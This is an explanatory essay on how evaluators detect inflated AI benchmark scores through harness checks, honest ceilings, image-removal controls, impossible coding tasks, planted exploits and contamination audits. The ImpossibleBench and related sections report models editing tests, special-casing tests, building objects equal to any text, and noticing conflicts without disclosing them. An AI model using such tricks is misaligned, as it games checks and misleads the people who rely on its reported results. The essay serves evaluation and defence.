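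A change in the test can exaggerate a jump in scores. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the headline figure went from about 48% to 97.6% for Astra, but Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark in between, on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, adds that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Part of the rise therefore came from correcting the test.

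The comparison is less surprising on the corrected problems. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces OpenAI's table, which lists Astra at 97.6%, Fable 5 at 87.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The percentages correspond to 40, 36 and 30 of the other 41. Astra's lead over Fable 5 is four problems, which is unlikely to look suspicious to anyone following the trend. The 2020 jump in protein-structure scores is a clearer case of a real result far outside the trend.

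### One model, two harnesses

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day and the same set of games, using a different harness. ARC Prize's results show how much the choice of harness mattered at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
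| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes mostly from memory. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, so it has to reconstruct much of its understanding from them. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With that memory, Astra does almost equally well at every level of effort.

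OpenAI had argued in July that the older setup understated its models' abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra also support its argument.

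Both of Astra's scores are true, but they measure different things. The Standard harness tests models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain is still very large, but more than a third of the apparent leap came from the change of harness.

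### Hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Comparing one test with another can miss odd patterns within a test. Exam boards can look for these with person-fit statistics, which measure how well a candidate's individual answers fit their total score. Someone who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong may have seen some of the answers beforehand or copied from a stronger neighbour.

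For example, suppose a candidate of a certain ability should have a 90% chance on each of five easy questions and a 10% chance on each of five hard ones. The expected total is 5. A candidate who gets three easy and two hard questions right also scores 5, but two easy misses and two hard successes make four surprising answers. Each answer had a 10% chance of being surprising, so the expected number is 1 and the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.95. Four surprises is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number (z = (4 − 1) ÷ 0.95 = 3.2). The normal approximation is poor with so few questions, and the exact chance of four or more surprises is about 1 in 80. This is enough to justify checking the seating plan for possible copying. On a longer exam, luck would be far less likely to produce the same proportion of surprises.

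The method relies on honest candidates finding roughly the same questions hard, but AI systems often find different questions hard than people do. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six runs would all have succeeded on only about 1.6% of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post critical of the measure, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of the tasks that take two to four hours.

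The unevenness extends across subjects. According to OpenAI, Sol had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics when it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can finish. Epoch AI's July 2026 newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, introduced a benchmark built on a complex board game that AI could not master. Such a record would look like cheating in a person but is ordinary in an AI system, so a person-fit statistic based on how hard questions are for humans would constantly flag legitimate scores. It would also miss a system that had seen every answer, because a system with a perfect score has missed no easy questions.

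Evaluators can reduce the false alarms by estimating each question's difficulty from the results of other AI systems. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test, and *AI Measurement Science* cites it as a precedent for AI evaluation. The method needs a record of each answer, however, and many developers publish only averages, which is why Ho and colleagues used average scores. Even with a record of each answer, differences between companies would remain, such as the Claude models' strength in code.

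Sorting tasks by how easy they are to cheat on is often more useful. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests accept a wrong solution. Across 134 submissions, models passed these tasks about 14 points more often than sound tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The gap shows where a score is likely to be too high, but it does not prove intent, since a weak test also passes honest mistakes.

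### What a mismatch justifies

A score that breaks the pattern justifies only a closer look. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress at a constant rate and ran a detector designed to flag when progress had at least doubled in speed. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using the detector only as a prompt for further investigation.

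With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm can multiply the odds of a real change by at most 2.6, which would raise a 10% probability to at most 23%. That rate applies to detecting changes in the overall trend. A detector for single odd scores would have a different error rate, which its users would need to measure in the same way.

Real progress can also depart from the trend. A forecast made in September 2024 from Ho and colleagues' data would have slightly underestimated the following year's results, probably because companies had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI now dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. An evaluator who treated every departure from the trend as cheating would have rejected some of the most important results of that period.

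An evaluator can start with the easier checks, confirming that the old and new scores come from the same problems and the same harness, and then running the system on a few related tests that do not share the suspect benchmark's weaknesses. If the mismatch remains, someone has to read the runs, as Poolside did. A score that fits the trend also deserves some checking, because a weak system can reach the expected score by cheating.

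### Trends built from inflated scores

Inflated scores distort the trend fitted to them. If every model's score were 10 points too high, the trend would have the right slope but the wrong level. If the inflation grows from one model to the next, the slope is wrong too. Suppose three successive models can solve 50%, 55% and 60% of a benchmark legitimately, but leaks and loopholes add 0, 7 and 14 points. The published scores are 50, 62 and 74, and the trend predicts 86 for the next model. If that model legitimately solves 65%, it looks like a failure, but if leaks and loopholes add 21 points, its score matches the trend and looks normal.

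Score inflation appears to have been growing. Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, ran SWE-Bench Pro in its usual harness and in a stricter one that blocks several ways of finding the answers. The stricter harness lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point, but it lowered the score of Opus 4.8, released less than four months later, by 14.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 20.7. Cursor treats the gap as an estimate of the effect of leaks, though a stricter harness may also remove some legitimate help. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an academic correction of the same benchmark, on which one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points.

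Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in one of them, but not of a fault they share. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Checking runs for reward hacking before fitting the curve, as METR does, removes the inflation that reviewers can detect. If nobody has rechecked the earlier scores, an evaluator can rerun a few older models on the repaired test and fit the trend to those results.

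## Finding limits that no honest system can exceed

Some tests have an honest ceiling, which is the highest score a system could get without contamination, reward hacking or luck. The ceiling is a property of the test, so it is the same for a weak system and a superhuman one. Unlike a trend, it does not move with each new release, and inflated scores cannot push it too high. If an exam's answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a student who answers every question correctly scores 90, and one who scores 100 has probably seen the key.

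An evaluator can estimate the ceiling of an existing test from its uncertain labels or faulty tasks. They can also build a test with a ceiling near chance by removing the information needed to answer, or one with a ceiling of zero by making the tasks impossible.

### Bayes error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture". Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the right category. Suppose that 30% of patients with identical-looking X-rays have a fracture. The best guess for each of them is "no fracture", which is wrong 30% of the time. A more capable classifier would do no better, because the missing information is not in the X-ray. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs, so the highest accuracy an honest classifier can reach is 100% minus the Bayes error.

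For two categories, the formula is

Bayes error = E[min(p, 1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that an input belongs to the first category, given everything the input shows, and E is the average over all inputs. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, estimate it by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each test item and averaging:

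estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

Here n is the number of items and cᵢ is the probability for item i. The method needs neither a classifier nor the inputs. One way to get the probabilities is to ask many people to label each item and use the share who choose the first category.

Suppose that five X-rays have a 100%, 90%, 70%, 20% and 0% chance of showing a fracture. The best possible classifier picks the likelier answer for each, so its chances of error are 0%, 10%, 30%, 20% and 0%. These average 12%, so it is right 88% of the time on average. With only five X-rays, it gets them all right about half the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504). With 500 X-rays in the same proportions, it should get 440 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.8. A score of 460, or 92%, is then about 3 standard deviations above the expected score of the best honest classifier.

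A classifier given only the X-rays cannot identify which patients were the exceptions. If it beats the limit by more than chance can explain, it probably has information about this test's labels. It may have trained on the test items, or its developers may have tried many versions and kept whichever did best on this test. Both are overfitting to the test set, which means fitting the chance features of one test instead of learning the task.

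The estimate has its own error. Ishida and colleagues prove that, when the probabilities are exact, an estimate from n items is within √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 8n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 3 percentage points for 500 items and 0.7 points for 10,000.

Small panels of labellers make the estimated Bayes error too low. If three people label an item whose true probability of belonging to one category is 70%, the smaller share of their votes averages 0.21 instead of 0.3, because they often all agree by chance. The ceiling is then too high, so some overfitting would go unnoticed. When someone knows which category is more likely for each item, Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by averaging the share of votes for the less likely category, even where it won the vote.

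Ishida and colleagues also applied the estimate to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. About 50 people had labelled each test image for a related dataset, CIFAR-10H. They merged the ten original categories into two in four different ways, such as animals and artefacts. In all four, an image-recognition model called the Vision Transformer had an error below the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible.

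The researchers first suspected overfitting, because the test set contained copies of training images. The model's error rose slightly on a version without the copies and much more on a fresh set of similar images. The model may therefore have overfit somewhat, but its error stayed below the estimated limit on both sets.

The better explanation was that the limit was too high. CIFAR-10's makers had collected images by searching for particular terms, shrunk them to 32 × 32 pixels and asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories, so they probably disagreed more than the original labels justified. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H answers, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the limit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a simpler model had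 an error of 3.85%, also above the estimated Bayes error of 3.48%. The researchers found no strong evidence of overfitting on either benchmark.

Disagreement between people gives the Bayes error only if it reflects uncertainty that the input cannot resolve. If experts are split over an X-ray but a faint line in it settles the question, a system that detects the line may honestly exceed a limit based on their votes. Estimating the limit from disagreement is safer when the labels are human judgments. Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores to estimate a Bayes error of 6.8% to 9.6% for acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2023. A claim that a program predicts those decisions from the review scores with 99% accuracy would need investigating.

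### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

A coding benchmark can have a ceiling below 100% because some of its tests reject correct code. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the histories of real software projects and checks a system's code with tests the system cannot see. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote a problem statement for each task and a list of requirements that specify the expected behaviour but not how to achieve it.

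OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. In a separate review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher, making the final judgment, found 200 broken.

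Some of the broken tasks have tests that require details not in the instructions. Others have instructions that omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Both flaws can make correct work fail. Other tasks have lax tests, which let incomplete work pass. Lax tests raise scores and do not lower the ceiling, so a calculation of the ceiling should leave them out.

| Share of the 731 public tasks | Engineers | AI agents and researcher |
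|---|---|---|
| Broken | 34.1% | 27.4% |
| Broken mainly because of lax tests | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| Broken in a way that can block correct work | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| Honest ceiling | 75.3% | 76.7% |

OpenAI published only the first two rows, and the others are calculated from them. In the same post, OpenAI reported that the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it did not name the model. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, which is 26 to 36 above the ceiling. If the ceiling is right, the system passed at least 26 tasks it could not have passed by correct work alone.

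Other evidence makes that plausible. Scores on this benchmark fell when testers blocked access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

But the calculation assumes that an honest system always fails a blocked task. OpenAI says strict tests reject "many" correct solutions, so some may pass. If a test requires a function to have a particular name, a system might choose that name by luck, or because it fits the style of the surrounding code. A system that passed every other task would need to pass only 15% to 20% of the blocked tasks to reach 80.3%. One that passed 90% of the other tasks would need to pass about half of the blocked ones. A more capable system needs to pass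 fewer blocked tasks, so the calculation is least conclusive for a system that may be superhuman.

The number of faulty tasks is also uncertain. An independent audit of the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That implies a ceiling of 76% to 85%, and 80.3% is near the middle of that range. But OpenAI closely reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged, and any faults that block correct work among the other 445 would lower the ceiling. The engineers also gave many tasks several labels, so some tasks whose main fault is lax tests may block correct work too.

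The total of 80.3% is therefore a good reason to read the runs, but it does not prove that anything improper happened. Looking at individual passes on blocked tasks is more useful. In one task from the Flipt project, the tests expect an operator named "is not one of" to return false for a value that is not on the list, so a correct operator fails. A system that passes may have known the tests, although it could also have made the same mistake as the project's original programmers.

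An earlier audit gives a similar ceiling for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, of 138 tasks its o3 model had not consistently solved, 82 (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the ceiling is about 84% if none of the 82 can be passed honestly. A score below 84% can still include passes on those tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved some that the company considered nearly impossible.

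### Removing the information that an answer needs

If a question asks what an image shows, an evaluator can delete the image and ask the question again. A system that relied on the image should fall to chance, which is 20% on a test with five options per question. A score well above 20% means the system can find answers without the image.

In *MIRAGE* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran this control on four leading models and six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They also often described the missing images in detail, with no sign of doubt. The results below come from MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each.

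| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

Random guessing would get about 400 questions right, with a standard deviation of 18. Without images, even the lowest-scoring of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 758 right, about 20 standard deviations above that. But it gained the most from the images, so its score with images is a better measure of its ability to read them than the other two models' scores are of theirs.

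The percentage of accuracy a model keeps without images can exaggerate the problem. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gets about half of them right. A model that scores 80% with images and guesses randomly without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy while learning nothing from the text. Comparing the score without images to chance avoids this.

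Asadi and colleagues then showed that a model could get a superhuman score on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. They took a small language model released a year before ReXVQA, a large benchmark of such questions, and trained it on the public questions and answers with the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a private test set, it beat every leading model tested, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, and outscored the average radiologist by more than 10%.

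The private questions were new to the model, so it probably had not memorised the answers. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. Removing the images exposed this problem. A fresh set of questions from the same source would not have, because such patterns can carry over to new questions.

If a model scores above chance on medical image questions with the images removed, that does not prove contamination. A question may describe the patient's age and symptoms, and a good doctor could often choose the likeliest diagnosis from those alone. Chance is the limit for an honest system only when the remaining text carries no information about the answer. Otherwise, the test shows how much of the score did not depend on the images, and an evaluator has to find out separately whether that part came from medical knowledge, patterns in the questions or leaked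 answers.

The wording of the control also affects the score. Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when the image was missing and the prompt didn't mention it. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, it scored higher without the instruction in 23 of 30 subject categories and lower in 5. An evaluator who asks the model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

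To clean the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks remained. Luck explains part of that loss, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 49% of questions.

The questions left after cleaning are also unusually hard to guess. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the cleaned one, which is below chance. Cleaning removed the questions the model had guessed correctly and left those where its best guess was wrong, so it could score this low even if it made some use of the images. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

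*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why models learn to ignore images. Training rewards correct answers, so when an image adds little information beyond the question, a model that ignores it can do almost as well as one that uses it. The paper also reports how much images improved accuracy in ten subject areas, with gains from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. A high score is strong evidence of visual ability in the subject with the largest gain, but almost no evidence of it in the subject with the smallest.

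### Tasks that no honest system can pass

Coding benchmarks allow a stricter control, the impossible task, whose tests no correct solution can pass. An honest system scores zero on such a task, so any pass is evidence of reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created these tasks by altering existing ones. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime.

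ImpossibleBench alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks in two ways. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so that the same calculation has to return, say, both 4 and 5. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, wrote the altered tests for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

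The alterations could be faulty, so Zhong and colleagues ran the altered SWE-bench tests on the reference solution and on the unchanged code. Both should fail, so they discarded the 8.8% of one-off versions and 3.4% of conflicting versions where either passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no reference solutions. GPT-5 passed only three of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%), so a few faulty alterations could explain that result, but not its 76% pass rate on the one-off SWE-bench tasks.

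Models could read and edit the test files, although they had instructions not to change the tests and to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or code that counted how often it had run and changed its answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

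The pass rate depends heavily on the set-up. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench version, giving models a way to report a broken task and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests cut the rate to nearly zero, although it also lowered scores on the original tasks. An evaluator should therefore run the impossible tasks with the same harness and instructions that produced the score in question.

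With matching conditions, a rough calculation can show how much reward hacking might have added to a score. Suppose that a system honestly solves a share a of the original tasks and hacks its way through a share h of the rest. Its score is then

S = a + (1 − a) × h, so a = (S − h) ÷ (1 − h)

On average, the models in *ImpossibleBench* scored 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks with visible tests and passed 38% of the conflicting versions. The formula gives (0.83 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or about 73%, so up to 10 points of the score could have come from hacking. This assumes that systems hack difficult tasks as often as impossible ones. Zhong and colleagues found that models hacked the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks, so the 10-point estimate may be too high.

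*EvilGenie* (2025) describes a benchmark that measures reward hacking on LiveCodeBench problems without using impossible tasks. It uses hidden tests, a check for edited test files and an AI judge. The judge worked well when the hacking was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little. But with ordinary tasks, someone still has to decide whether a pass was legitimate. Any pass on an impossible task is illegitimate, so Zhong and colleagues could use their impossible tasks to test AI monitors. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

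### Later work on impossible tasks and planted exploits

If a model learns to hack, its pass rate on impossible tasks should rise, and one experiment suggests that it does. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Its pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks on newer Claude models, with 120 to 180 attempts per model. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the instructions and one that contradicted them. Each model made 120 attempts.

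| Study | Model | Pass or cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |
| Ozer and Nti | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Ozer and Nti | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| Ozer and Nti | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Ozer and Nti | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a fifth of the tasks in one study and none in the other, so neither rate is a fixed trait of the model. Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the models that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it. There was no cheating in any of the 280 further attempts, across seven models.

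That result complicates the claim that every pass is a hack. The original instructions told models to follow the specification, but also said that a task counted as accepted only when every test passed. A model could reasonably have read this as permission to satisfy the tests. However, GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes and clearly disclosed it in only 27%. A pass on an impossible task proves that the solution departs from the specification, but it shows that the system broke a rule only if the instructions made the rule clear.

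Another approach is to leave the task solvable and plant an exploit in it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text-based games with a simulated file system. Some files contained the solution to a puzzle, a bug in the game's code or an opponent's private instructions. The software automatically recorded a hack when a model used one of these. Across 12 models and 21 games, the hack rate averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

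An honest system can win here, so a high score is not suspicious by itself, and the evidence of cheating comes from the trap. The trap can be oversensitive because it counts opening the hidden solution file as a hack, even if the model was only looking around and never used the answer. But evaluators can vary the difficulty of tasks with planted exploits, which they can't do with impossible tasks. Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more often as the games became harder, the opposite of the pattern in *ImpossibleBench*. Evaluators cannot yet assume that a hack rate measured at one difficulty applies at another, and the formula above depends on that assumption.

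### When the supposed limit is wrong

A score above a limit can mean that the system cheated or that the limit is wrong, as it was for CIFAR-10. Suppose that 20% of systems cheat and half of those exceed the limit. Suppose also that the limit has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case half of honest systems would exceed it. Systems that cheat and exceed the limit then make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of all cases, and honest systems that exceed it make up 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so a system above the limit has a 71% chance of having cheated. If careful checking reduces the chance of a wrong limit to 1%, the chance of cheating rises to 96%.

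Limits based on what human experts can do are especially risky. Radiologists widely believed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image, which would mean that no honest system could beat chance. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and their models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays.

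Such a result would normally suggest a leak. The models might have been using a confounder, something else in the data that tends to accompany race, such as body size, disease or the hospital's equipment. Gichoya and colleagues tested how well the likely confounders predicted race without the images.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray image | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
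| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The models also did well among patients with no recorded disease and within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, where AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.81 using the images and 0.61 using breast density and age together. Removing bone-density information from chest X-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

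Gichoya and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on differences in how hospitals take and process images. The models still worked on data from other hospitals, and they still worked when trained on images from a single hospital or type of machine. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough for almost the same accuracy. Models kept high accuracy even on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

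These checks make a simple leak unlikely, but they do not explain what the models detected. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that accounted for the result, and they say that many small differences might contribute together. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays from another institution reached an AUC of only 0.66, and Gichoya and colleagues could not test their models on its data. Still, an evaluator who assumed that no model could do better than chance would have rejected a result that survived repeated attempts to explain it away.

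*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well between institutions, and further experiments suggested that the models were inferring race from known confounders. The doctors' scepticism was largely justified for ultrasound, although similar scepticism about X-rays was wrong.

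## Checking whether the system had already seen the answers

A score can be low enough to achieve without leaked answers and still come from them, so an evaluator has to check for contamination separately. This means finding out what the system could have read and when.

### How answers leak

A system is most obviously likely to have seen the answers in its training text. Language models learn from terabytes of web pages, more than anyone could inspect by hand, and those pages include benchmarks, discussions of benchmarks and worked solutions. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues ways that test material gets into training data. A developer can search for exact copies of test questions and delete them, but will miss rewordings and near-duplicates. In the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 3.3% and 10% of test images, respectively,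 have a near-identical image in the training set.

A model can also get the answers indirectly. If a developer trains it on the output of another model that has seen the test, it may learn the answers even though the developer never used the test itself. Leech and colleagues call this contamination laundering. Companies that train on their users' conversations may end up training on test questions that users have pasted into a chat. And a model with search tools may find the answers during the test, as the models at Poolside did.

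Because waiting for real events is slow, evaluators often test forecasting by asking about past events as if they were still to come. A model trained on text from 2025 has already seen who won an election in 2024. Limiting a model's searches to pages dated before the vote helps only partly, because websites revise old pages without changing the date. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If someone builds a test in 2026 from questions that are already settled, and one asks whether a certain minister will resign before 2030, the answer must be yes, because nobody could settle a "no" until 2030.

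Results like these look like ability because a remembered answer is still correct. They can also be unspectacular. According to Leech and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 74.4% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. An improvement of that size could easily have been mistaken for the gain from a new generation of model.

The formula used earlier for reward hacking also shows how partial exposure blends in. If a system can honestly solve a share a of the questions and has memorised a share f of them, chosen at random, then

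score = a + (1 − a) × f

A system that can solve 60% of a test's questions on its own, and has already seen the answers to a quarter of them, scores 70%. That score is well below any ceiling and probably close to the trend in earlier scores.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects, so the problems and their fixes were on the web before the benchmark existed. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limits or from flaws in the benchmark.

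The audit behind the ceiling of about 84% examined 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). The model had attempted each task 64 times. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. About 49 tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. About 26 had tests that were too wide. In one, the description covers a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests also check fixes for two more. The remaining 7 or so had other faults.

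GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Earlier models may have passed some of them too, so contamination does not necessarily explain all of that rise.

In one example from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that such a parameter might have arrived around Django 4.1, and the model added it. A programmer who had read Django's release notes could have done the same, so this may not be cheating. But the score is supposed to predict how well the model can fix software whose next version nobody has written yet, and this knowledge would be useless for that.

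To measure the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, the tested model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's reply, such as "Let me be precise about the wording." After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model had revealed, from "none" to "strong", and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. Since GPT-5 might give the answer away by accident, a second judge checked cases rated "strong" for hints that revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

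All three models recalled some reference solutions or details of them. Given a phrase from one description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including its exact new condition. Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted the comment above the lines the fix changed, word for word. Given only a task's number, Gemini supplied details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

Arbitrary details are the best evidence that a system had already seen the answers. The bug in Gemini's task let a username end in an invisible line break, and many programmers who knew that would write the same short repair. But skill does not help anyone guess a line number or the wording of a stranger's comment, so checking for such details can still work on a superhuman system. The dead code in the Rybka case was the same kind of evidence.

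The audit shows that models from three developers had seen some of the tasks. It does not show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples of strong recall but no count of them. OpenAI reported that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gave no figure. The probe left out reasoning models. On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead until its faulty tasks became known, the same probe found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix.

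### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. Some benchmark makers put a unique marker, called a canary string, in every file so that developers can find and remove any page containing it. Searching the data works equally well for weak and superhuman systems because it does not depend on the system's ability.

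Checking whether a system had already seen the answers is easier with access to its training data. Leading developers rarely disclose what they train on, partly for commercial and legal reasons, so outsiders have to take their word that they filtered the data. Filters also miss paraphrases, translations, and questions copied without their canary strings. Asking the model to recite the test, as OpenAI did, doesn't require the training data, but a failure to recite proves little. A model may have learned enough from a solution to pass the test without being able to repeat it, and developers can train models not to recite text at all.

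### The order of the questions

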